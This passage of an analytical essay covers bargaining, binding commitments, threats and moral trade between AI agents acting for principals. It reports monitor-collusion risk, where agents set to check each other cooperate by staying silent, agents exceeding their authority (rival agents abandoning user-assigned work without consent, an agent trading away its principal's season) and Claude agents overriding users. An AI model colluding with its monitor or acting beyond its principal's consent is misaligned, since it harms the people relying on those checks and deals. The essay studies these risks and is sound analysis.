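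Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used plain English instead of code. Each of the nine players was a short document that explained when it would share a sum of money and when it would keep all the money. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the first player's policy to the second. The winner shared with anyone who would share with it. The player that always shared came eighth, and the one that never shared came last. One player refused to share with the generous player because that player's generosity also benefited the selfish one.

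An agreement written in prose is less likely to break when reworded than one written in code, but the judge can misread it. Prose also has its own problem with circularity. If two agents each promise in writing to share only with those who would share with them, their promises are equally consistent with both agents sharing and with both refusing.

### What binding promises make possible

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) treats programs as one example of a commitment device, which chooses a party's action after seeing which device the other party has chosen. A lawyer can be another. Suppose each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and fights everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring the tough one, and if both spouses do it, they settle peacefully.

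Each agent's commitment device has to respond to the other agent's device, not to the other agent's final action. Kalai and colleagues show why with the example of two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Two agents would have the same problem if one promised to copy the other's action and the other promised to do the opposite.

Their theorem covers every two-party game with a finite list of possible actions. It states that one set of voluntary devices can support any outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that gives each party at least as much as it could secure whatever the other did. If neither can file objections, the charity and the trust can each secure −3 by going ahead with their own plans. Binding promises can therefore support the deal at 0 each, but they can also support −3 each, or a lottery in which the charity pumps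 60% of the time and the flood bank always stays shut. Under that lottery, the charity averages 1.2 and the trust averages −3, which is no better for the trust than the boundary.

Parties that can make binding promises still have to choose which ones to make. Kalai and colleagues expect people to talk first and then sign the same contract, as a buyer and a seller do in an estate agent's office. They also suggest offering a restricted set of commitment devices that leads only to efficient or fair outcomes. A platform that hosts agents could do this by supplying standard contracts.

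The lotteries let two people in a moral trade toss a coin without a referee to decide whose project they will both work on. Before learning the result, each signs a contract to join the first person's project if their numbers match and the second person's if they don't, and seals it in an envelope with the number 1 or 2. If at least one of them picks a number at random, each project has an even chance of being chosen.

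The theorem assumes that both sides know what each stands to gain or lose. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to private information by letting a device disclose facts only to certain other devices. For example, the charity's program could show its accounts only to a program that had bound itself not to raise its price afterwards. This can make every worthwhile trade possible in some cases where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise rule that out.

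An agent can bind itself to a threat as easily as to a promise, and an outcome that suits both parties may be bad for everyone else. When shops promise to match any competitor's price, for example, each does best to charge the monopoly price, because none can gain customers by undercutting. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI agents meant to check on one another. If each is tempted to report the other, the cooperative outcome is for both to stay silent, which harms the people relying on the checks. In their experiments with simple programs, the more each program could learn about its opponent, the more cooperation the programs could sustain. Trading partners should therefore welcome being able to learn about each other, but a developer would want to prevent this between an agent and its monitor.

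### When circumstances change

An unbreakable promise is costly when the facts change. Suppose a drought makes pumping worth $8,000 to the charity instead of $2,000, while the trust still loses $5,000. The table shows the charity's result and then the trust's, in thousands of dollars, if the trust keeps its side of the deal.

| | Ordinary summer | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbreakable promise** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
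| **Breaking costs 3, paid to the other side** | 0, 0 | +5, −2 |
| **Breaking costs 5, paid to the other side** | 0, 0 | +3, 0 |

A payment of 3 is enough to make the charity keep its promise in an ordinary summer, but in a drought the charity still pumps, and the trust bears part of the loss. A payment equal to the harm gives the best result in both cases. It works like a liability rule and has the same weakness, since somebody has to measure the harm. If the promise were unbreakable, the charity would have to ask the trust to release it, and the trust could charge anything up to 8.

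Krier wants some rules to stay fixed for a different reason. If property rights were always open to renegotiation, nobody would invest in anything that depended on them. He suggests agents could put a price on stability, keeping basic property rights fixed while noise and parking rules stayed negotiable. For the marsh, this might mean a long-term agreement about who owns the flood bank and a new deal each summer about whether to open it.

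Unlike a person, an AI agent that makes a promise can be replaced by a software update before keeping it. If the charity's developer replaces the model behind its agent, a partner running Tennenholtz's rule will treat the new version as a breach and open the flood bank, even if the charity meant to keep its word. A partner that judges agents by their behaviour would need to test the new version. If the old agent kept its promises only because of its values or its memory of past dealings, the new one may have neither reason to do so. A lock on the pump or a deposit in the charity's name survives the update, so longer deals should bind the principal or the equipment rather than depend on a particular model.

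### Promises by the strongest party

Deposits, contracts and courts all need someone strong enough to collect from whoever breaks the deal. Krier discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. People with political power can't credibly promise not to misuse it later, because no outsider can enforce a contract against the sovereign.

Suppose new ditches would bring the charity 10 and cost 4 to dig, and the government promises to tax away only 3. The charity would gain 3 overall. But once the ditches are dug, the government could take all 10, leaving the charity with a loss of 4. A charity that expects this won't dig, so the government doesn't collect its 3 either. Making negotiation between agents easier doesn't help, because the two sides had no trouble agreeing on terms.

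Krier proposes making abuse more visible and harder to carry out. When agents negotiate openly, everyone can see the price of what a government takes. He would also automate audits, dispute resolution and the monitoring of public spending. But an audit can only show that the government has broken its word. People still need to be able to vote the government out, sue it or refuse to deal with it. A government that controls the auditing software could also turn it off.

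Repeated dealing can make an agreement binding without a stronger party to enforce it. If the ditches had to be dug again every year, the government would gain 7 once by breaking its promise and then lose 3 every year, so it would keep the promise if its discount factor δ were at least 0.7. A government that expected to lose power soon would not be that patient. A company that runs the agents, holds their deposits and writes its platform's rules is in a similar position, except that its users may be able to leave and a court may be able to hold it to its promises.

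### Promises that rest on values

An agent might also keep its word because it thinks promises matter. If others can tell that it does, they can trust it without a meter or deposit, and its promise covers things the contract doesn't mention. Suppose the contract forbids the charity to run the pump, and the charity's agent instead digs a channel that drains the same water from the marsh. The agent has followed the wording of the contract, but anyone who cared about the promise would see that it had broken the deal.

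*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need a richer way to represent values than a ranking of outcomes. A ranking can record that an agent prefers keeping the deal to breaking it, but not why. An agent that knows the reason for a promise should cope better with situations the parties did not foresee, such as a drought or a channel. Written principles give reasons, but the paper argues that unstructured text leaves too much to the model's interpretation. It calls for "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values and shared norms, like keeping promises, from passing tastes and outside pressure. The paper acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical.

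Tewolde and colleagues prefer devices that work between selfish agents, because training an agent to behave well protects its partner only if that agent's developer or user chooses it. Without a device, nearly all the models they tested defected nearly all the time. But the researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, and none of the models had promised anything, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent would keep its word.

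The trust can check a lock on the pump much more easily than it can check the values of the charity's agent, so it should insist on formal guarantees where a breach would be damaging and easy to define. A contract can't list every channel someone might dig. For breaches it doesn't cover, the trust needs a partner that cares about the deal's purpose, or at least wants another deal next summer.

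## Threats and the fallback that bargaining needs

A binding threat can affect a deal before anybody signs it, because both parties measure their gains against the fallback. A party that can make the other's fallback worse can demand better terms.

Suppose the charity and the trust can freely object to each other's plans, and the charity's agent has become efficient enough to file a full set of objections for 1, while the trust still has to spend 4. Values are in thousands of dollars, so the two sides can pay each other. Each still does better by objecting, so without a deal the charity ends at −1 and the trust at −4. If both agree to refrain, they save 5 between them. Splitting that gain equally leaves the charity at 1.5 and the trust at −1.5. The table gives the charity's result and then the trust's.

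| Fallback | Without a deal | Deal that splits the gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Objections cost each side 4** | −4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Objections cost the charity 1 and the trust 4** | −1, −4 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| **Protected boundary** | −3, −3 | 0, 0 |

All three deals leave the marsh wet and the fields dry. In the second, the trust also pays the charity $1,500 only because the charity can obstruct more cheaply than the trust can. A protected boundary removes that advantage and restores the result of 0 each.

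### Choosing a threat before the talks

Nash's original bargaining rule took the fallback as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties that can threaten each other. In the model, each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two sides then bargain, and their fallback is the result of carrying out both threats.

Let *S* be the total value of the best joint plan, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what the two sides would get if they carried out their threats. If they can pay each other in money, the first side ends up with

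½(*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)

and the second with the rest of *S*. Each side therefore wants a threat that would hurt the other more than itself. On the marsh, *S* is 0, because no plan has a higher total than mutual restraint. The best threat for each side is to go ahead with its own plan and object to the other's. The difference *d*₁ − *d*₂ is then −1 − (−4) = 3, which gives the charity 1.5.

A party may even gain by threatening something it would not want to do. Suppose the trust would lose 6 by objecting but only 5 if the charity pumped. If the talks failed, the trust would do better to let the charity pump. The charity would end at 2 − 1 = 1 and the trust at −5, so a deal based on that fallback gives them 3 and −3. If the trust threatens to object anyway, the fallback becomes −1 and −6, and the deal becomes 2.5 and −2.5. The trust gains 0.5 because carrying out the threat would leave the charity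 2 worse off and the trust only 1 worse off.

The charity has no reason to give way unless it believes the threat. Nash's model assumes that both sides must carry out their threats if they fail to agree. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Agents that can commit through their code may also come closer to meeting Nash's assumption than people usually do.

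### Gauthier's proviso

Philosophers who derive morality from a contract need a fallback too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their "state of nature" serves as the "no agreement position" of bargaining theory. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that bargaining should start from a position in which nobody has gained by making somebody else worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land for themselves leave "enough, and as good" for others. He rejects James Buchanan's proposal to start from the result of everybody acting without cooperation, and John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the result of carrying out threats.

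The argument is partly about fairness and partly about stability. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that an unfair starting position is likely to make the final agreement unfair too. On stability, *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on Gauthier's book, quotes his response to someone who seizes what he has produced and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

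To apply the proviso, we compare each party's position with what it would have been if the other party were absent. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) discusses Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river and kills the fish of a neighbour downstream. The dumping does not violate the proviso, because the polluter would gain just as much if the neighbour did not exist. The charity's pumping and the trust's flooding satisfy the proviso for the same reason, so it is compatible with the boundary at −3 each.

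However, the proviso also seems to allow the charity's objections. Without the trust, the charity could pump without interference and get 2. By objecting, the charity protects itself from a flood it would not face if the trust were absent, and it still has only 1.5 after the trust pays. The proviso clearly forbids an objection only when the plan is harmless and the charity objects so that the trust will pay it to stop. Somebody still has to decide whether the charity's jurisdiction includes the right to object to a harmful plan.

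Hubin and Lambeth also object that the proviso lets people do great harm to others to avoid a slight loss of their own. They add that it seems to excuse a cruel slave owner if an even crueller one would otherwise own the same people, since those people would be worse off without the first owner.

Another of their cases, which matters more for moral trade, involves two farmers in a valley who both care about being the better farmer. The skilled one enjoys outdoing the other, who would rather be alone than outdone. The skilled farmer gains from an interaction that makes the other worse off, so the proviso forbids him to farm as well as he can unless he compensates the unskilled one. Hubin and Lambeth think this gives the unskilled farmer bargaining power he has no right to.

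Gauthier avoids such cases by assuming that the parties don't care about each other's affairs. But Victoria's moral trade with Paul happens because she cares what he eats. If every setback to such a concern counts as a harm, an agent could strengthen its bargaining position just by caring about more things. If none counts, the proviso may not protect the trust at all, since the trust's losses come from its concern for the marsh.

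### A safe place to walk away to

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, defends boundaries on the more practical ground that they give bargaining a stable fallback. Bargaining theory usually treats the fallback as constant, but what happens after the talks can depend on what people did during them. For example, someone who receives an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation might go to the police instead of simply going home. A constant fallback makes sense only if each party has a safe place to walk away to, which norms such as minding your own business and leaving people alone in their homes provide.

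Critch uses "boundary" to mean something that really separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a network firewall or a national border. To find the fallback, he would ask whether a strong physical boundary already exists and, if not, whether a social convention protects one. If neither exists, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing which side they would be on, to respect each other's boundaries.

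These questions are easy to answer for an agent's passwords and files, which access controls can protect whatever anyone thinks of the agent's goals. They are harder to answer for the marsh, because the same water runs through both properties. A fence can keep the trust's staff away from the pump, but the parties would still have to settle whether the charity may lower the water on the other side. It is easier to use Critch's method to identify what each party controls than to settle disputes about side effects.

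A strong party, such as the charity here, may not want a boundary. The charity gets 0 from a deal if the boundary is the fallback, compared with 1.5 if the fallback is a round of objections. If the talks fail, it ends at −3 under the boundary, compared with −1 after the objections.

Gauthier's point about stability gives the charity some reason to accept. If it lost more than 1.5 each summer to checking on a resentful partner, it would do better with the fairer deal. The charity's advantage may also be temporary, because a better AI agent could reduce the trust's loss from objecting to 1, and the equal split would then return to 0 each.

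But a party that expects to stay stronger, and can easily enforce its terms, has neither reason. If the trust bound itself to refuse any deal based on power, the charity could bind itself to refuse any deal that ignored its power. A party that wants nothing from its neighbour doesn't need a deal, so rules about fair bargaining won't restrain it. A court, a platform or another outsider then has to uphold the boundary.

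If a boundary fails, the parties may still have others to fall back on. In a comment on Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that failed talks could escalate in stages, each with tighter, less comfortable boundaries and a new chance to bargain.

### Extortion and executed threats

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how extortion differs from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. He may still prefer paying to having the threat carried out, so the deal can look like a Pareto improvement if we compare it only with the situation after the threat was made.

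MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats that people carry out. They argue that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future on some moral views, because producing harm may take far fewer resources than producing enough good to make up for it. Suppose 99% of resources were spent well and 1% went into carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well did good. The total would be 99 − 100 = −1, so the future would be worse than nothing.

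The danger is also severe on views that give suffering extra weight, and on views that count goods and bads separately and limit how much value goods can add but not how much bads can subtract. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future would still be likely despite some executed threats if goods and bads are added together, the value of goods is limited, and bads don't weigh especially heavily.

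Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude we should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable. They say they have not studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them.

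### Bad behaviour for sale

People can also do something harmful first and wait for an offer. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Gauthier's proviso sensibly counts Paul's diet as an honest fallback if he would eat meat whether or not Victoria existed, but not if he started only to get her money, because then he is trying to gain by making her worse off. As with counterfactual trust, though, Victoria may not be able to tell whether he would have eaten meat anyway.

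Ord accepts that such incentives could use up much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that they would make things worse overall. If people strongly believed that a certain kind of offer did more harm than good, they would stop making it. Suppose Victoria values one person's vegetarianism at 5 and pays 2 for it. She cares about animals wherever they are, so if news of the payment leads one other person to start eating meat, the net result for her is 5 − 2 − 5 = −2. She then has reason to stop making the offer.

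This reply is less convincing for ordinary Coasean bargains. If the wetland trust pays the charity not to pump, farms elsewhere may draw up pumping plans so that their own neighbours will pay them not to pump. The trust bears none of that harm, so it may keep paying even if the practice does more harm than good overall. The reply also doesn't cover extortion, where the person making the threat starts the negotiation. Bob can stop offering money, but Alice may already have bound herself to carry out the threat.

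### Races to commit first

A party can also gain by binding itself to a demand before the other side does. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed bargaining as a contest of tactics in which each side considers the expectations its actions create. Suppose the charity and the trust have a protected boundary, so that each ends up at −3 if they fail to agree. If the charity binds itself to accept no deal that gives it less than 2.5, the trust can get −2.5 with a deal or −3 without one, so it does better to give in. The trust can make the same demand of the charity.

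| | Trust stays flexible | Trust commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity stays flexible** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **Charity commits** | 2.5, −2.5 | −3, −3 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each side does best to commit if its partner is flexible and to give in if its partner has already committed. Each therefore wants to commit early, perhaps before it has learned much about the other, but if both commit at once, they lose the deal.

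If neither side can see the other's move, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy has each committing with probability 5/6. The talks then fail about 69% of the time, and each side's average payoff is −2.08. AI agents may be able to commit within milliseconds, which makes it easier to commit first but leaves less time to notice that the other side is also committing.

### Refusing to reward threats

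The simplest remedy for threats is never to give in to them. Suppose a threatener demands 3 from a target. If the threat is carried out, the threatener would lose 1 and the target would lose 5. If the target refuses with probability *r*, and the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal, the threatener's expected gain is 3(1 − *r*) − *r* = 3 − 4*r*. Threats stop being profitable once the target refuses more than three quarters of the time. An opponent who knows that the target always refuses has no reason to threaten it.

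The policy works only if the opponent learns of it in time. If the opponent has already committed, or doesn't believe the target will refuse, the target suffers a harm of 5 that it could have avoided by giving up 3.

An agent that refuses threats also faces the problem of counterfactual trust. "Pay me or I'll pump" is extortion only if the charity would not have pumped anyway, so the agent has to judge what the charity would have done without the prospect of payment. Refusing every such demand would mean missing many good deals, while accepting them all would encourage the agent's neighbours to buy pumps just so they could demand payment.

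### Surrogate goals

Another remedy makes an executed threat less harmful instead of trying to prevent it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a rival unless the rival leaves the market. The rival can give its AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the rival cares about. The agent now cares as much about stopping the company from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements, so the company can threaten to burn the money instead with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the company carries out the threat, the company loses $100 and the rival is unharmed.

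Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has less reason to resist it. The parties also don't have to agree on who would have won the original dispute. But the company has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money, even though the business would rather the agent ignored threats to burn it, since refusing them is harmless. If the agent treats both threats alike, the company also has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The business could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that might lead to more harm if the company didn't know about the surrogate goal.

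Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money (the surrogate threat), and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. A prompt that explained the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. So did a method that asked the model, in separate conversations, to recognise a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The last conversation never mentioned the surrogate threat, so the model could not refuse more readily on the grounds that nobody would get hurt.

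The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked, for example, whether the models would try to stop people burning money when nobody was making a threat. The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could only give in or refuse. In early trials, some models hardly ever gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to get usable behaviour. The experiments show that developers can give a model this kind of goal, but they don't show that an opponent would believe the model has it.

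Surrogate goals also don't stop extortion itself. The threatened business may still leave the market, and the company that threatened it keeps whatever it gains.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however they would have acted without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they consider a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which is better depends on how the two would have played, which may be unknown. The parties may also disagree about it. If the charity and the trust each expect the other to back down, neither will accept a coin toss, even though both might get −3 without it.

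Simply making a clash less harmful can leave both sides worse off. If a clash on the marsh left each side at −2.4 instead of −3, each would do better by committing, whatever the other did. Both would always commit and end at −2.4, which is worse than the −2.08 they averaged before.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this by keeping the strategic structure of the game the same. The parties first agree what real actions and payments will follow from each pair of moves, then play a token game by writing their moves on paper. They choose the actions and payments so that each party's new payoff is its old payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither side then has a reason to play differently, and no outcome is worse for anyone than before.

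Payments between the charity and the trust cannot achieve this in the table above. Three of its four outcomes already have the highest possible total, 0, so the parties cannot raise one side's result there without lowering the other's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution for such cases is to sell a bet to an outsider:

1. The charity and the trust agree that if both commit, they will hold back in reality, which saves the 6 they would have lost. Each will then pay 3 to whoever owns the bet, so each still ends at −3.
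2. They sell the bet before playing and put the money in escrow, so that neither learns the price until afterwards.
3. They play as they would have done anyway, then share the sale price equally.

Each side is now better off by half the sale price in every outcome. An outsider who expects a clash 69% of the time would pay up to about 4.17. At that price, each side gains 2.08, which raises its average from −2.08 to 0, the same as if the two had never clashed. Unlike the charity and the trust, the outsider could lose money.

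The buyer profits from a clash, so the parties must keep the buyer from influencing them. They also must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Enforcing the contract is even harder, because after a clash each side owes the buyer 3, and both would rather cancel the contract and keep the money. If they expected to get away with this, a clash would no longer be expensive and both would commit more readily.

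*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, an earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, looks for improvements that need only commitments others can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses programs that renegotiate. Each program starts with its usual demand, and if the demands clash, both switch to an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash. The guaranteed improvement is relative to what the same initial demands would produce without renegotiation. If the prospect of renegotiating led agents to make tougher demands, they could lose some or all of the benefit, as in the example of the softened clash.

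A game may have many safe improvements, and the parties then have to agree on one. This can start a new round of bargaining, though with less at stake if they have already ruled out the worst outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes and found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, since any payment that favours one player comes from the other.

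These methods also don't correct an unfair starting point. If objections leave the charity at −1 and the trust at −4, a safe improvement only has to leave each no worse off than that. The charity keeps the advantage of losing less from obstruction than the trust does. Trade may therefore depend on boundaries as well as replace them, because removing that advantage requires someone to protect a boundary before the talks begin, even if the agents then trade away the rights it gives them.

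## What an agent may trade away for its principal, and who else is affected

When two agents trade rights, the rights usually belong to their principals. In some runs of Anthropic's experiment with rival software agents, all the agents agreed to a test, and the two that lost abandoned the work their users had asked for. None of the users had consented. People outside a deal can also lose from it, and often no agent represents them.

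### Authority to bind a principal

Suppose the wetland trust's agent promises to keep the flood bank shut all summer, and the charity's agent offers publicity in return. The charity will recommend the trust to its donors but will go on pumping. The trust never asked for publicity, but its agent has read in an old annual report that the trustees want to raise awareness of wetlands, so it values the offer at 3. The trustees would value it at 0.5, and the charity would lose 0.5 by providing it.

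| | Charity | Trust, as its agent sees it | Trust, as the trustees see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Publicity deal** | +1.5 | −2 | −4.5 |

The agent believes it has gained 1 for the trust, but the trustees are 1.5 worse off than under the boundary. Both agents agreed to the deal and neither lied, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, because the trustees' own view determines whether they are better off.

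The law of agency deals with this problem for human representatives. If the trustees had told the agent it could give up the summer's flooding for publicity, it would have had express authority. A representative also has implied authority to do whatever the job normally requires. For an agent managing a flood bank, that would normally include postponing an opening for a few days so a neighbour could bring in a harvest, but it would hardly include giving up a whole season, since the trust exists to keep the marsh wet.

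The trustees could also approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. They would have to know the important facts and accept the whole deal, not just the publicity. Until they decided, the charity wouldn't know whether the deal would go ahead. A short deadline would stop the trustees from waiting until August to see whether they needed the flood bank, then approving the deal only if they didn't.

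The charity can't see the trustees' private instructions, so the law also considers how the agent's authority appeared to the charity. If the trust had told the charity to settle all water questions with its agent, the trust might have to honour the deal even if it had secretly forbidden the agent to make it. A court might also treat the software as the trust's tool and its promise as the trust's own. Human agents who claim authority they lack may have to compensate the other side, but an AI agent has no money, so one of the principals has to bear the loss. The charity's agent should therefore ask for a signed statement of what the trust's agent may agree to.

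By these standards, the rival software agents probably had implied authority to stop sabotaging one another, since a truce left every user's options open. Only the users could decide whether to give up the assigned programming language.

### Developers' rules for dealing with other agents

Anthropic expects its models to bargain, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its general-access models, gives the example of Claude negotiating for one person with an AI agent that represents another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return and may be suspicious of those that show ill intent. It doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, which count only as information. The charity's agent could therefore make Claude an offer for the flood bank but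 could not order it to keep the bank shut.

*Claude's Constitution* says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, though it may keep its opinions to itself. If opening the bank were worth $2,000 to the trust, Claude could presumably ask for $3,830 to keep it shut, but it could not claim that opening it was worth that much or invent a rival offer. If Claude refused to answer questions only when the truth would weaken its position, its refusals would reveal the truth, so it would have to refuse such questions routinely. One reason for the strict rule is that Claude deals with so many people that a seemingly justified lie in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

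Askell and Carlsmith also put support for human oversight ahead of helpfulness. A Claude agent therefore shouldn't offer to help another agent avoid its overseers, however good the terms.

OpenAI's rules focus more on authority. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 principle that compares a model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The model may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. In the example above, publicity was a new subgoal and the lost season was a new cost, so the trust's agent should have asked first.

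The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, dates from October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds its ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text and tool outputs had no authority by default, and the same presumably applies to messages from another party's agent.

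Under the new version, models also must not treat a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The trust's agent did this when it guessed that the trustees would like the publicity. Another new rule forbids models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This should stop an agent that is forbidden to deceive officials from paying another agent to do it.

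Both developers' rules let an agent bargain within what its principal has agreed to. OpenAI's 2025 principles also leaned towards non-interference by asking agents to prefer reversible actions and cause as little disruption as possible. However, Mowshowitz reports that a user can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. A neighbour's protection may then depend partly on the person who gains from ignoring it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still respect firm safety limits, take account of the foreseeable consequences of their actions and consider the circumstances of the people affected.

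These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Claude agents often overrode other users' requests in the group-order experiments.

### Moral externalities

A deal that both principals have approved can still make the world worse in other people's view. Ord calls this a negative moral externality, by analogy with trade that harms people who took no part in it. When Paul gives up meat, for example, somebody who values traditional livestock farming may regret it. The deal also has positive externalities, since other vegetarians and people who care about global poverty will be pleased.

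Ord accepts that the bad effects could outweigh the benefits if they were common enough, but he thinks this is very unlikely if people of all views trade often enough. He also expects each trade to have many positive externalities. If there is one correct moral view, trades might make the world worse by its standards even if nobody holds it. He thinks this is also unlikely, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. If those views were systematically wrong, that would be a more serious problem than moral trade.

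His first reason depends on who gets to trade. Suppose three groups have different values, and each deal between two of them is worth 2 to each and −1 to the third. If every pair of groups makes one deal, each group ends up with 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If the same two groups make all three deals, they gain 6 each and the third loses 3. People who can't afford a capable agent could end up in the third group's position. So could animals and future generations, unless somebody bargains on their behalf.

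Ord's claim about the overall effect would also be hard to check. He points out that there may be no sensible way to add up gains across different moral views, and that many moral theories reject measuring such gains.

### Contracts that are harmless one at a time

In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (2007), the economist Basu discusses the principle that governments should not stop adults from making voluntary contracts that harm nobody else. He considers this a good default that governments violate too often, but argues that a class of contracts can be harmful even if each contract alone harms nobody.

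In his example, three people can each sign a contract. Each prefers to sign regardless of what the others do, and nobody minds when one other person signs. If they sign one after another, each signature is a Pareto improvement. Yet all three may prefer the outcome where nobody signs to the one where everybody does.

This is possible because small differences that nobody notices can add up to a large one. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two grains from three, but they can easily tell one grain from a thousand. Basu also gives a version with infinitely many people, in which everyone is worse off if infinitely many sign, but no single signature changes whether that happens.

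The harm can also come from effects that are tiny but real. Suppose each of 1,000 people can sign a contract that gives them 1 unit of welfare and takes 0.002 from each of the others. Nobody would notice such a small loss, but if everybody signs, each person ends up with 1 − 999 × 0.002 = −0.998. An agent that checked only whether a contract noticeably hurt anyone would approve all 1,000, even though the losses from each contract add up to 1.998, which is more than the gain of 1. Basu's own argument is stronger, because it applies even if a single contract has no effect on anyone else's welfare.

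Until the 1930s, American employers commonly required new workers to sign yellow-dog contracts, promising not to join a union. Congress outlawed these contracts in 1932. An individual worker might well have gained by signing one to get a job. But if many firms demanded the promise, jobs without it might have got worse, which would have hurt the workers who most wanted to keep their right to join a union. Basu has shown only that this harm is logically possible, and says economists would still have to establish that it happens in a real market.

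AI agents could spread such contracts quickly. A property developer's agent might offer every homeowner in a district $500 for a promise never to join a bargaining club like the ones Krier proposes. Each owner's agent could sensibly recommend accepting, because one acceptance would make little difference. But if most owners accepted, no club would be large enough to bargain with the developer, and the owners who had refused would lose too. Preventing this harm would take a law or a platform rule covering all such contracts.

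Basu doesn't think inequality between the parties is enough reason to cancel a contract. If courts regularly threw out agreements between rich and poor people, the rich would stop making them, and poor people would find it harder to get loans or jobs. A rule against deals between strong and weak agents could shut out the people with weak agents in the same way.

### Trade and collusion

In the pricing game described earlier, the sellers' agents traded with one another, but the buyers bore the loss and didn't know about the deal. The table sorts deals by who bears the loss and whether those people know about the deal.

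| | The dealmakers' own principals lose | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| **The losers know** | A concession that the principal approved | Open pressure, such as an announced boycott |
| **The losers don't know** | An agent exceeding its authority | Collusion, such as secret price-fixing |

Secrecy matters because people who know about a deal can object to it, take their business elsewhere or complain to a regulator. But a public deal can still do harm. For example, competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing to fix prices, even if they announce the agreement.

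Basu describes a case in which everyone knows what is happening. A landlord tells a village merchant, "If you trade with a labourer who has refused my offer, I'll stop trading with you." Suppose the labourer's dealings with the merchant are worth 3 to him. If he refuses the landlord, he loses the merchant's trade and gets nothing. He will therefore accept work that leaves him 2.9 worse off, because he keeps 0.1, though he would have had 3 if the landlord had left him alone. All three have acted within their rights, since people may normally choose whom to trade with, but Basu thinks we could reasonably say that the landlord has coerced the labourer. A non-interference rule wouldn't stop an AI agent with many trading partners from using the same tactic.

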